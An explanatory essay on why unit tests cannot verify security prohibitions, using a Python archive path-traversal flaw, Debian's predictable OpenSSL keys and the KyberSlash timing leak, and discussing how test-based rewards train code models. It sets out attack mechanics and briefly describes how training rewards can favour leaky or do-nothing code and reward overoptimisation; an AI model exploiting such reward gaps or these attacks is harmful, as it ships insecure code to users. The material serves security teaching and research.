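# Security and other negative requirements in code: why unit tests cannot check them and why they make poor training signals

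## What a negative requirement is, and how code models are trained on tests

A negative requirement is a rule about what a program must never do, whatever input it receives. For example, an online shop must never show one customer another customer's address, and an encryption library must never leak its key. Positive requirements describe what a program should do when people use it as intended, such as adding tax or sending a receipt. Most security requirements are negative because attackers look for any input that makes the program do something its owner didn't want.

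Programmers usually check positive requirements with unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with an input the programmer picked and compares the result with the right answer. Over the past few years, developers of code models, which are large language models that write programs, have also used unit tests for training. They run the model's output against the tests and train the model towards the programs that pass. This has helped make the models good at writing code that works, but security has lagged behind. Benchmarks keep turning up model-written programs that do everything the user wanted and also let an attacker in. Much of the reason is logical, and a very small program can show it.

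### A function that passes its tests

A web application lives in the folder /srv/app. Its users upload archives (single files that bundle many others, as .zip and .tar files do), and the application unpacks them into /srv/app/uploads with this Python function:

```python
import os, tarfile

def unpack(archive, folder):
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        for entry in tar:
            if entry.isfile():
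                target = os.path.join(folder, entry.name)
                os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
                with open(target, "wb") as out:
                    out.write(tar.extractfile(entry).read())
```

To test `unpack`, a programmer builds an archive containing readme.txt and images/logo.png, calls the function, and checks that both files arrive with the right contents. Further tests might try an empty archive or a file name with spaces. These are functional tests, which check that a program does what its user wants, and `unpack` passes them all.

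Now an attacker uploads an archive that holds readme.txt and a file named ../settings.py. In a file path, two dots mean the folder one level up. The function joins the name to the folder and gets /srv/app/uploads/../settings.py, which the operating system resolves to /srv/app/settings.py. The attacker's file replaces the application's settings. Because those settings are Python code, the attacker's code runs the next time the application starts. The function reports no error and still puts readme.txt in the right place, so a test that looks for that file passes.

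Security engineers call this weakness path traversal. It is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE describes it as a program building a path from outside input without neutralising special elements in it, so that the path leads out of the folder meant to contain it. GitHub's CodeQL, a static analyser (a tool that looks for flaws in source code without running it), has a rule for the archive version. CodeQL's *Arbitrary file write during tarfile extraction* shows a short program with the same weakness, which calls the extraction method of Python's own archive library, *tarfile*. According to the library's manual, since Python 3.14 that method refuses by default to write outside the destination. The function above writes its files with its own code instead of calling that method, so the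 protection does not apply.

### Some inputs and all inputs

A passing test shows that the program behaves well on one input. The negative requirement is that the program doesn't write outside the folder on any input. A program can pass any number of tests and still violate this requirement, because the input that causes the violation may be one that nobody tried. A single failing test is enough to prove a violation.

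Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He allowed exceptions in the same work, and a newsletter essay, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, explains them. If a function has only finitely many possible inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying every one. Tests also prove the absence of bugs for the inputs they cover. Neither exception helps much with archives, which can hold any number of files with almost any names.

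Passing tests can still help estimate an upper limit on how often a program fails. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n randomly drawn inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 passes and no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most about 1% of inputs. After a million passes and no failures, the limit is about three in a million.

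This bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs, and an attacker's inputs are not. Someone who tries `unpack` on a million random names made of lowercase letters will never try one containing `../`, and can truthfully report a failure rate near zero for lowercase names. An attacker deliberately submits a name with `../` that makes the function fail every time.

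Random testing can miss a flaw even when it draws from the whole space of inputs. Suppose a program misbehaves for exactly one value of a 32-bit number. There are about 4.3 billion such values, so a million random tests have a 0.023% chance of hitting the bad one. The claim of "at most three failures per million" is true, but anyone who reads the source code and notices the comparison can still find the flaw. Dijkstra's exception, exhaustive testing, would help here, because a tester running a million tests a second could check every value in about 72 minutes. For a 64-bit number, that would take about 585,000 years.

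### What a run can reveal

Computer scientists have precise terms for such requirements, which separate those a test can observe being violated from those it cannot. Leslie Lamport introduced the term "safety property" in 1977 (it is unrelated to AI safety). *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes a safety property as one requiring that some "bad thing" does not happen during a program's execution. Formally, a run of a program is a sequence of states, and a property is the set of acceptable runs. It is a safety property if every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation could make it acceptable.

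"Never write outside the folder" is a safety property, because once `unpack` has written the attacker's bytes to /srv/app/settings.py, nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. By contrast, the requirement that unpacking must eventually finish is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property. No finite run can refute it, since the program might still finish later. Safety properties are therefore easier to test, because one run can show a violation if the tester picks the right input and looks in the right place.

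Some negative requirements can't be checked by looking at a single run. For example, a function might compare a password guess with the stored password character by character and stop at the first difference. It always returns the right answer, so it passes its functional tests. But it takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are correct, so an attacker who times enough guesses can work out the password one character at a time. To prevent this, the running time must not depend on the secret. A single run that takes 40 nanoseconds neither meets nor violates that requirement. A dependence can be seen only by comparing that run with another that uses the same guess and a different secret.

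Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements of this sort hyperproperties in 2008. Under the older definition, a property is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. A program satisfies a hyperproperty when the set of all its runs is one of those sets. A test for the timing rule has to run the program at least twice and compare the times. To confirm the rule, a tester would need to compare every pair of runs that differ only in the secret, which is much more work than trying every input once. Timing also varies with whatever else the machine is doing, so the tester has to separate a small effect from noise.

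A test must run the program and then decide whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. Testers call the part that decides the test oracle. For a positive requirement the oracle is usually easy to write. For example, it might check that the file readme.txt exists and contains certain bytes. For a negative requirement the oracle is often the hardest part of the test. To catch the attack on `unpack`, it has to examine the disk outside the uploads folder, and no one would think to look there unless they had already thought of the attack. A fuller oracle would also check the network, the log files and the memory of other processes for anything that should not happen there.

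The oracle also needs information about what the user intended. *PEP 706* (Viktorin, 2023), the design document behind the newer defaults in Python's archive library, points out that a backup of a Unix workstation should preserve symbolic links (files that point to another path) into the system's configuration. In an ordinary bundle of data, the same kind of link could expose the password file. The behaviour is the same in both cases, and whether it counts as a violation depends on what the archive was for.

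Having a language model write the tests does not remove the difficulty. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on oracles written by models, which can record what a program does instead of what it should do. A model that reads `unpack` might well write a test asserting that `../settings.py` arrives one folder up, because the code puts it there.

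### The program that does nothing

Here is another version of the function, which no attacker will ever use to write outside the uploads folder:

```python
def unpack(archive, folder):
    return
```

It never writes outside the folder because it never writes anything. A logician would say that it satisfies the requirement vacuously, and the same trick works for any rule made up only of prohibitions. A server that answers no requests leaks no data. So a score for security alone has an absurd optimum, and anyone who measures or trains for security has to score it together with function. Benchmarks do this with a joint pass rate, the share of tasks on which a program passes both its functional tests and its security tests. (A security test attacks the program and checks that some named bad behaviour does not occur.)

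Real programs seldom go so far, but milder forms of the problem are common. CodeQL's page recommends a repair that rejects any archive entry whose name contains two consecutive dots. This blocks ../settings.py, but also a harmless file called draft..txt. Viktorin rejected a proposal for a class named SafeTarFile partly because the name would be misleading, since no one can make general archive operations safe from every kind of unwanted behaviour without interfering with legitimate uses. Each added restriction removes some functionality, and a designer has to decide how much of that loss users will accept.

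### How a model learns from tests

Training a code model on tests is a form of reinforcement learning, which uses a numerical reward to steer a system towards whatever scored well. The trainer gives the model a task, such as "write a function that unpacks an archive into a folder", and the model writes several programs for it. The programs differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random. A sandbox (a sealed-off environment) runs each program against the task's tests and returns a score, typically the fraction of tests passed. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that programs like those that scored above the group's average become more probable and programs like those below it become less probable.

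In symbols, let y_i be the i-th program, r_i its reward, r̄ the average reward of the group, and p(y_i) the probability with which the model writes that program. The update is proportional to

Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇ log p(y_i)

where ∇ log p(y_i) is the direction in which to change the parameters in order to make y_i more likely. Everything the model learns from the group comes through the differences r_i − r̄. If all the programs score alike, each difference is zero and so is the update. It makes no odds whether they all scored full marks or all scored nothing.

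To train for security as well, developers generally add a second term:

r = (1 − w) r_func + w r_sec

Here r_func is the functional score, r_sec is a security score between 0 and 1, and the weight w sets how much security counts. Le and colleagues use this form with w = 0.5. They set r_sec to 0 when their system observes a violation and to 1 otherwise, including when the system could not determine whether a violation occurred.

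Suppose the model has written four versions of `unpack`. One works but follows `../` out of the folder, one works and stays inside, one passes half of its functional tests, and one does nothing. The table gives each version's distance from the group average with w = 0.5, first when the security check misses the flaw and then when it catches it.

| Version of the function | r_func | Distance from average, flaw missed | Distance from average, flaw caught |
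|---|---|---|---|
| Works, writes outside the folder | 1 | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| Works, stays inside | 1 | +0.19 | +0.31 |
| Passes half of its functional tests | 0.5 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 |

When the check misses the flaw, r_sec is 1 for all four programs. This adds 0.5 to every reward and to their average, so the term cancels out of the update. The trainer then pushes the model towards the leaky version as hard as towards the sound one. A security check that never fails a program has the same effect on training as no check, even though the training log shows a perfect security score.

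When the security tests catch the flaw, the sound version scores highest. But the leaky version and the empty one tie for last with 0.5 points each, because the empty function does nothing and so passes every security test. A trainer could instead give credit only to programs that pass both kinds of test. Most early attempts would then get no reward, and a model can't learn from a group of attempts that all score zero.

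A check also helps training only when some of the programs sampled for a task pass it and others fail. If a check catches a flaw in one program out of a hundred, and the model writes eight programs per task, only about 8% of the groups will contain both a program that the check caught and one that it did not. The remaining groups carry no information about that flaw. The same is true when the model makes the mistake every time, because the check flags all eight programs and the trainer has no better version to prefer. The measured score is also only a proxy for what the trainer cares about, and further training may keep raising the score after real security has stopped improving, a problem called reward overoptimisation.

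Functional tests became the standard reward because they mostly avoid these problems. Early code models learned only by imitating existing code. *CodeRL*, published by Hung Le and colleagues in 2022, ran a model's programs against unit tests during training. A separate network, the critic, learned to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass, and its predictions helped divide the credit among individual pieces of text. *RLTF* (reinforcement learning from unit test feedback), published by Jiate Liu and colleagues in 2023, generated and tested new programs as training went on. In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the comparison with a group average described above, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Its R1 model of January 2025 was trained with GRPO, with test cases providing the reward for programming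 problems.

By then the method was moving from short exercises to whole software projects. Jiayi Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real Python repositories, with tests that check whether a model's change solved the problem. In 2026, Le and colleagues used the unit-test pass rate as their functional reward and focused on the security term. The companies behind the largest commercial models publish few details of their rewards, so what outsiders know about current practice comes mainly from open research like this.

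Training on tests works well for functional requirements. The task's author knows the right answers, ordinary inputs expose most mistakes, and a group of eight attempts usually includes some that pass and some that fail. Each of these advantages may disappear when the requirement is negative.

### Testing for what must not happen

Negative tests exist, and good teams write them all the time. OWASP SAMM, a model from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project for assessing how well an organisation secures its software, recommends both positive and negative testing. Its positive requirements include some security rules, such as locking out a user after six failed login attempts, which a tester can check by failing six times. For negative testing, it advises teams to write abuse cases, which describe how an attacker might misuse a feature, and to turn them into concrete tests.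 One of its examples is an attacker who uses the password-reset page to find out which accounts exist. It also calls for a regression test for every bug the team finds and fixes, to catch the bug if it returns.

The same guidance covers fuzzing, which means sending a program random or malformed data to try to make it crash. Fuzzing finds bugs that people miss, and testers don't need to know in advance what the flaw looks like. But the simplest way to detect a flaw when fuzzing is to watch for a crash, and `unpack` does not crash when it overwrites the settings file.

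All of this is worth doing, and a test that feeds `unpack` an entry named `../settings.py` and then inspects the parent folder would have caught the flaw. But that test checks only one forbidden case, while the prohibition covers every route out of the folder. CodeQL's repair bans names that contain double dots or begin at the top of the file system, and a programmer who adopted it could write a passing test for each ban. Yet the repair examines only names. An attacker can send an archive whose first entry is a symbolic link called `docs` that points to `/srv/app`, followed by a file called `docs/settings.py`. Neither name breaks a rule, but on a Python version without the newer default, the library creates the link and then writes the file through it into `/srv/app`.

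Python's own archive library shows how long the list of cases can get, even with capable people working on it. The basic ../ problem received a public identifier, CVE-2007-4559, in 2007 (CVE numbers label individual vulnerabilities, as CWE numbers label types). According to *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, the forum thread that led to Viktorin's proposal, developers had discussed it on and off ever since without reaching a conclusion. Viktorin's solution was a set of filters that inspect each entry just before extraction, because earlier entries, such as links, change what later ones do, and the combined effect is hard to work out in advance. The strictest filter, called "data", refuses both plain paths and links that lead outside the destination. He still warned that the library would not be suited to untrusted archives without further inspection.

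Three vulnerabilities show that the warning was sound. In June 2025, the US National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2025-4517 Detail*, which describes archives that write arbitrary files outside the destination even with the "data" filter on. A year later, *tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory* (Ulbrych, 2026) reported another escape, through links with empty or folder-like names. Less than three weeks after that, *tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory* (Ulbrych, 2026) reported a flaw left by an incomplete fix for an earlier one. The library checked a link at one depth in the folder tree, then recreated it at a shallower one. A link at a/b/link that points two levels up stays inside the destination, but the same link at the top level points outside it.

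*CPython* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message forwarded to a security mailing list, announced another escape in August 2026. It involves names such as `../evil/../dest/sub/file`, which leave the destination folder, `dest`, and come back in. The filter resolved the whole path, found that it ended inside `dest`, and let it through. The library then created the intermediate folders from the name as written, including `evil`, which is next to `dest`. The harm is small, since only empty folders appear outside `dest`. But `unpack` would have the same fault if its author repaired it in the obvious way, by resolving the path and checking where it ends before creating any folders. A test that looked for misplaced files would pass, because the file itself lands in the right place.

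## Debian's predictable keys, 2006–2008

A test can find an overwritten settings file on the disk, but other violations leave no such evidence. A cryptographic key must never be guessable, yet for almost 20 months computers running Debian, a widely used free operating system built on Linux, produced keys that all worked but that an attacker could look up in a list.

OpenSSL is a library that many programs use to create keys and encrypt network traffic. On 13 May 2008, Debian's security team announced in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) that the random number generator in Debian's copy of OpenSSL was predictable. Luciano Bello had discovered the fault, labelled CVE-2008-0166. It came from a change Debian had made, so it affected only Debian and systems derived from it, such as Ubuntu. The first faulty version entered Debian's development branch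 on 17 September 2006 and reached ordinary servers with the stable release of April 2007.

### Two lines of code

The change began with a warning from a tool called Valgrind, which watches a running program and reports when it uses memory that nobody has filled with a known value. Such reports usually point to a bug. As Edge (2008) recounts in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, a Debian user complained in April 2006 that Valgrind was reporting OpenSSL's random number generator. Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, traced the reports to two lines. Both read as follows:

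```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

The line mixes the contents of a block of memory, `buf`, into the generator's internal state. Cox (2008) explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that OpenSSL's developers sometimes mixed in leftover memory on purpose, hoping to add a little unpredictability. This did no harm, but it set off warnings in every program that used OpenSSL, which made it hard for programmers to find the warnings about their own mistakes.

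One of the two lines was in the function that programs call to get random bytes. There, `buf` was the space where the output would be written, and its old contents hardly mattered. OpenSSL already had a build option that left this line out. The other line was in the function that programs call to feed unpredictable data into the generator, where `buf` held that data.

On 1 May 2006 Roeckx asked on an OpenSSL mailing list whether he could remove both lines, and said he did not know what effect this would have on the generator. A reply from an openssl.org address favoured removing them if it helped with debugging. Another person had used the existing build option and seen no more warnings from OpenSSL. Cox suspects that the developers answered without checking which functions the lines belonged to. Debian then removed both lines.

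### How the process number decided the key

A program can't compute unpredictability. What it can do is take a short secret, called a seed, and stretch it into a long stream of bytes that look random. A function that does this is a pseudorandom generator, and it is deterministic, so the same seed always gives the same stream. OpenSSL kept its secret in a pool of memory, which it updated with a hash function (a function that scrambles any input into a short string of fixed length). This Python sketch leaves out most of the detail:

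```python
import hashlib, os

pool = bytes(20)                     # twenty zero bytes

def mix(data):
    global pool
    pool = hashlib.sha1(pool + data).digest()

def add(seed):
    mix(seed + len(seed).to_bytes(4, "little"))

def random_bytes(n):                 # for n up to 20
    mix(os.getpid().to_bytes(4, "little") + n.to_bytes(4, "little"))
    return hashlib.sha1(b"output" + pool).digest()[:n]
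```

A program first calls `add` with bytes that the operating system has gathered from unpredictable events, then calls `random_bytes` whenever it needs random data. Debian's change amounts to deleting `seed +` from the body of `add`. The function still accepts the seed and mixes in its length, but ignores its contents.

Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) describe in *When Private Keys are Public* what an attacker then needs to know. The pool starts as zeros, and the program's code fixes the order of the calls and the number of bytes in each. Only the process number remains unknown. The operating system gives one to each running program, and OpenSSL's `random_bytes` mixes it in on every call so that two copies of a program that start with the same pool don't produce the same "random" numbers. Debian's process numbers stayed below 32,768, or 2^15. Number 0 belongs to the core of the operating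 system, so the Debian Wiki counts 32,767 possible streams for each type of machine.

The machine type matters because the generator mixes in numbers as they sit in memory, and their layout depends on the processor. Yilek and colleagues counted three types. The presence of a small file called .rnd in the user's home directory also changed the result for OpenSSL's own key-making command, and if the file was missing, so did the version of OpenSSL. This gave three further cases. All the possible keys of one size therefore numbered

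32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912

and making them all took hours to days. An attacker had to do this work only once, by running the faulty generator with each process number in turn and storing the pairs of public and private keys. A server shows its public key to everyone who connects. The attacker looked it up in the list and read off the private key next to it, which was enough to impersonate the server and, with the commonest form of encrypted connection at the time, to read recorded traffic.

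OpenSSL kept a running estimate of how much unpredictable data it had received and was designed to produce no output while the estimate was low. This safeguard also failed because, as Cox notes, the modified function kept raising the estimate while adding nothing to the pool.

Weimer advised users to replace all the keys that the faulty versions had made, including those for SSH (remote login), OpenVPN and the certificates that identify websites. Users of GnuPG and GnuTLS, which had their own random number generators, could keep their keys. Installing the repaired package did not fix existing weak keys, and replacement was slow. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers almost daily and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable at the start, 30% still were almost six months later. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) reports that 31,111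 SSH servers still had Debian's weak keys in 2013. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, found 855 more among the keys that internet domains use to sign email, and could have forged signed messages from domains such as cisco.com.

### The tests that pass

Suppose a careful programmer had written tests for Debian's package in 2006. The natural first test creates a key pair, encrypts a message with the public key, decrypts it with the private key and compares the result with the original. This test would have passed, because the code that built keys from random numbers was correct and the two halves of each key always fit together. A test that the key has the requested length and that its secret factors are prime would also have passed, since the faulty generator supplied candidates that looked like any others.

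Signing a message and then verifying the signature succeeds too, though for one type of key the test itself would have given the secret away. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), the signer picks a fresh secret number k for each signature. A signature on a message with hash h is a pair (r, s), in which r depends on k and

s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q

where x is the private key and q is a public prime. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this into

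x = (sk − h)r⁻¹ mod q

and everything else on the right is public. On an affected machine k came from the faulty generator, so an attacker could try the few candidates and use r to recognise the right one. That is why Weimer told users to treat every DSA key that had ever signed anything on an affected Debian system as compromised, even if a sound machine had made it. The signatures verified perfectly.

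Known-answer tests, the standard check on cryptographic code, feed a published input to a function and compare the output with the published result. For encryption, the key is part of the input, so the test never calls the random number generator. A test of the generator would need a fixed output to compare with, but OpenSSL's output changed with the process ID.

The remaining candidates are statistical tests of randomness. The simplest counts the ones in a long run of bits. In a million random bits, the count falls between about 499,000 and 501,000 in 95% of trials. Others check for repeated patterns or correlations between neighbouring bits. Debian's generator does as well on these tests as the original, because the hash function scrambles its input thoroughly even if someone can guess it. The digits of pi also do well on such tests, though anyone can look them up. In the comments below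 his article, Cox wrote that the generator would have passed any randomness test he could imagine that ran in a single process.

One automated check, Valgrind, did distinguish the two versions, but its results favored the broken one: it reported problems before the change and stopped reporting them afterward. In *The perils of security tools*, Laurie (2008), a member of OpenSSL's core team, blamed the disaster on "blindly fixing" what security tools report. That is a little unfair to Valgrind, since reading uninitialized memory is a real fault in C and the warnings did get in people's way. But removing the harmless line would also have stopped most of the warnings, and a count of warnings can't show which of the two edits a programmer made.

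### Counting duplicates

With only 32,767 possible keys of a given kind, two users will sooner or later get the same one. The number of keys it takes is surprisingly small, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. Suppose that each key starts from one of N equally likely states. The second key differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The chance that n keys are all different is the product of these terms, which is close to

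exp(−n(n − 1) / 2N)

Setting this to one half gives n ≈ 1.18√N. For N = 32,768, √N is about 181, so about 213 keys give an even chance of a duplicate, and 500 keys give a chance of about 98%. With a sound generator and a 128-bit seed, an even chance would take roughly 2 × 10^19 keys.

A test that makes 500 keys and looks for duplicates misses the flaw if the programmer runs it in the obvious way. The formula makes a duplicate seem certain, but it assumes starting states drawn at random, and an operating system assigns process numbers in order. A script that runs the key-making command 500 times gets 500 different process numbers and therefore 500 different keys. Making all the keys inside one program also produces no duplicates, because the process number stays the same but the pool changes with every call.

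A reader of Cox's article later proposed a test that makes 100,000 keys. This would work if each key came from a new process, because the process numbers would repeat. But the test would take hours, and few projects would run it after every small change unless they had reason to suspect the generator.

A much quicker test is to run the program twice with the same process number and different seeds, and check that the outputs differ. A tester can fake the process number by replacing the system function that reports it, as people later did to compile lists of weak keys. This test would have exposed the fault in well under a second. But only someone who already suspected that the seed had no effect, and knew that the process number could hide this, would think to run it. Cox thinks that if OpenSSL had not mixed in the process number at all, every key would have been identical and somebody would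 have noticed long before the stable release.

Some people found the duplicates by accident. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug*, Finnie (2024) describes setting up virtual servers in 2007 and finding that more than half of those running the new Debian release had the same SSH key. His installation script ran just after a machine first started, and every machine had started the same programs in the same order, so the key-making command usually got the same process number. On such machines two keys could be enough for a duplicate. Finnie couldn't reproduce the problem because he would first look around the system or download the script by hand, and each extra command advanced the process number by one or more. He replaced the duplicate keys and gave up, and understood the cause only when Debian published its announcement the next year. Bello seems to have found the flaw by a similar accident.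 According to a chat log posted under Cox's article, he needed a lot of prime numbers for something and noticed that some repeated.

Even after the announcement, the weak keys were hard to detect. Debian released a script that compared a user's keys with a list of bad ones, but it failed to flag keys that contributors to the Debian Wiki had made on machines they knew to be faulty. The first list covered keys of the usual length made by the SSH program. OpenSSL's own command used the generator slightly differently, so it produced a different key from the same process number.

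### What a secure generator is

Cryptographers needed a definition of randomness that a predictable generator could not satisfy by looking random. The one they use dates from the early 1980s, from work by Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali and by Andrew Yao. It imagines a procedure D, called a distinguisher, that receives a string of bits and answers 1 or 0. The string is either the output of the generator G on a random secret seed s, or a truly random string u of the same length. The distinguisher's advantage is

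| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] |

which is the difference between how often it answers 1 in the two cases. A generator is secure if every efficient D has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the seed, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. More generally, a cryptographic scheme is sound if no efficient attacker can break it with more than negligible probability.

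A battery of statistical tests is a small set of distinguishers, chosen in advance without this particular generator in mind. A generator that passes them may still fail others. A distinguisher that defeats Debian's generator is easy to write. It takes 32 bytes of output from a known program on a known type of machine, recomputes what the generator would have produced for each process number, and answers 1 if the bytes match any of the results. It always answers 1 on Debian's output, and on 32 truly random bytes it answers 1 with a probability of at most 2^15/2^256, or 2^−241, so its advantage is almost exactly 1. Its 32,768 short calculations take a modern computer a fraction of a second. The same attack on a random 128-bit seed would take about 10^22 years at a billion guesses a second.

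Nobody can run every efficient procedure, including those not yet invented, so cryptographers use proof by reduction. Such a proof shows that any successful attack on a scheme would also solve a problem they believe to be hard.

The simplest way to encrypt with a generator is to combine each bit of the message with a bit of G(s), flipping the message bit wherever the generator's bit is 1. If an attacker can choose two messages of equal length, see the encryption of one of them, and guess which it was with probability ½ + ε, then anyone can use that attacker to build a distinguisher. Given a string z, the distinguisher picks one of the two messages at random, encrypts it with z, shows the result to the attacker, and answers 1 if the guess is right. If z is truly random, the encrypted message is also random and carries no information about which message was picked, so the attacker is right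 exactly half the time. If z came from the generator, the attacker is right with probability ½ + ε. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore ε, which must be negligible if the generator is secure. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so it also covers attacks that no tester has thought of.

The proof depends on several assumptions. It assumes that a secure generator exists, which mathematicians have not proved. Proving it would also settle the P versus NP problem by showing that the two classes differ. The proof also assumes that an attacker sees only the encrypted message, while a real attacker may be able to measure how long the computer took to produce it. It applies to the scheme on paper, and the code may do something else. Finally, it requires the seed to be random and secret. Debian's change left the hash function alone but made the seed predictable, so the theorems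 about the generator, though still true, no longer applied to Debian's version.

Programmers can also prove things about the code itself. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) cite the Debian change as an example of the errors that motivated their work, and note that formal verification rules out such errors relative to a specification. Here the specification would have had to require that the seed's bytes affect the pool. Debian's version would have met a specification that required only that `add` accept any seed without crashing and update the pool.

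### What an automated grader would see

Suppose a code model in training had to write the seeding function, and half its attempts used the seed while half discarded it. A grader that makes a key with each attempt and tests the key would give them all full marks. No output of the bad version is wrong, because a sound generator could also have produced each of its 32,767 keys. The defect is in how often each key comes up across all the machines that run the code. Because every attempt gets the same reward, the training update is zero. If the trainer also deducted marks for memory warnings, the model could learn to prefer Debian's edit.

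A reviewer who reads the source has a better chance of catching such a mistake than a grader that only runs the code. Cox believes an OpenSSL developer who had seen the old and new files side by side would probably have caught this one. The grader would have to compare outputs from many runs and vary the right things between them. The unpredictability of keys is thus a hyperproperty, like the timing rule for passwords.

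Google has tried this on a scale that no training sandbox could match. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small module that ran cryptographic operations on about 600 million Android devices over two months in 2024 and sent back the results. The researchers pooled 1.5 trillion samples by device model and chipset. In some tests they loaded their own private key, so that they could solve an equation like the DSA one above for k and check whether the device's secret numbers were random. They found weak RSA keys, which Google traced to a vulnerability it had already fixed, and a new vulnerability in how Unisoc's chips made signatures, which the chipmaker confirmed.

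Even so, the analysis consisted largely of known attacks and standard randomness tests, so a generator with an unfamiliar weakness could pass it. The module also timed each operation only to the millisecond, through software that added noise, and the researchers warn that it can't detect every timing leak.

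## KyberSlash: secrets leaked through running time

Debian's faulty generator left duplicate keys that a few people happened to notice. A program can also leak a key when every output is right and every key is sound, because an attacker can learn something from how long it takes to run. Paul Kocher introduced timing attacks on cryptography in 1996, and developers of cryptographic libraries have since tried to write what they call constant-time code. Its running time may vary with public facts, such as the length of a file, but must not depend on a secret. Programmers therefore avoid branching on secret values, using them to choose a memory address (recently used memory loads faster), and feeding them to processor instructions that take longer for some numbers than for others.

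Kyber is a method for two computers to agree on a key over a public network, designed to withstand quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology standardised it in 2024 as ML-KEM. A server publishes a public key, and a client uses it to produce a ciphertext and a shared key. The server then runs decapsulation, which uses its secret key to recover the shared key from the ciphertext. Kyber's designers wrote their reference code with no secret-dependent branches or memory addresses, and several libraries adopted the code. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) showed that it still leaked the server's secret key through the running time of a division.

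### A division by 3329

The client's message is 256 bits long. Kyber encodes each bit as a number, 0 for a zero and 1665 for a one, and does its arithmetic on a circle of 3329 numbers, where 3328 is next to 0. Encryption adds small errors to these numbers. After decrypting, the server rounds each one to 0 or 1665, whichever is closer, and the reference code did this in one line of C:

```c
t = (((t << 1) + KYBER_Q/2)/KYBER_Q) & 1;
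```

`KYBER_Q` is 3329. The line doubles t, adds 1664, divides by 3329, drops the remainder and keeps the last bit of the quotient. For t = 832 it divides 3328 by 3329 and gets 0. For t = 833 it divides 3330 and gets 1. The divisor is public, but t must stay secret because an attacker who learns something about t for ciphertexts of their own choosing can recover the key.

A slash in C doesn't have to become a division in the compiled program. Compilers usually replace division by a constant with a multiplication, which is faster. For instance,

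(((2t + 1665) × 80635) >> 28) & 1

where >> 28 drops the last 28 binary digits, gives the same bit as the original line for every t from 0 to 3328. A programmer who compiled Kyber in the ordinary way and read the machine code would have found a multiplication and no leak. But with the option `-Os`, which asks for a small program and is common on embedded devices, the widely used compiler gcc kept the division.

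### Why the tests passed

A known-answer test for Kyber supplies a secret key and a ciphertext and compares the resulting shared key with a published one. According to PQ-CRYSTALS's *Software*, Kyber's own test program creates keys, runs both sides of the exchange and checks that the shared keys match. A division gives the same quotient whether it runs fast or slowly, so all these tests passed.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped. The line above has only 3,329 possible inputs, so a tester could use Dijkstra's exception and try them all. That would prove that the line always returns the right bit, but the key would still leak through the running time.

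Adding a stopwatch to the test isn't enough either. On one of the boards that Bernstein and colleagues attacked, a decapsulation takes about 900,000 cycles (ticks of the processor's clock). No published answer exists to compare that figure with, since a sound implementation may be slower or faster. Like the timing rule for passwords, the rule here is a hyperproperty. If T(c, s) is the time taken for ciphertext c and secret s, the rule requires

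T(c, s) = T(c, s′)

for every c and every pair of secrets s and s′. A known-answer test looks at one pair (c, s) at a time.

### Recovering the key

The attacker sends ciphertexts to a device and times each decapsulation. Bernstein and colleagues first did this on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small computer with an Arm Cortex-A7 processor. There gcc turns the division into a call to a subroutine, which takes 20 cycles longer when the number being divided is at least 3329. This happens when t is at least 833.

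In Kyber512, the smallest version, the secret key consists of 512 whole numbers between −3 and 3. The attacker builds a ciphertext for which 255 of the 256 values of t always fall between 1865 and 2297, where division is slow whatever the key is. The remaining value is

t = 208 − 72s

where s is one of the secret numbers. If s is 3, t is −8, which is 3321 on the circle, and the division is slow. Any other s puts t between 64 and 424, where the division is fast. An extra 20 cycles therefore tells the attacker that s = 3. Replacing 72 with −72 singles out s = −3, replacing it with 107 separates 2 and 3 from the rest, and a small change to the ciphertext moves the attack on to the next secret number.

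Real timings are noisy, so the program repeated its measurements, using up to 1,835,008 decapsulations. After each batch it guessed the secret key and checked whether the guess reproduced the public key. It found the key in all ten experiments, each of which took between two and about three and a half hours. An earlier version that read the clock differently succeeded in only two of three experiments.

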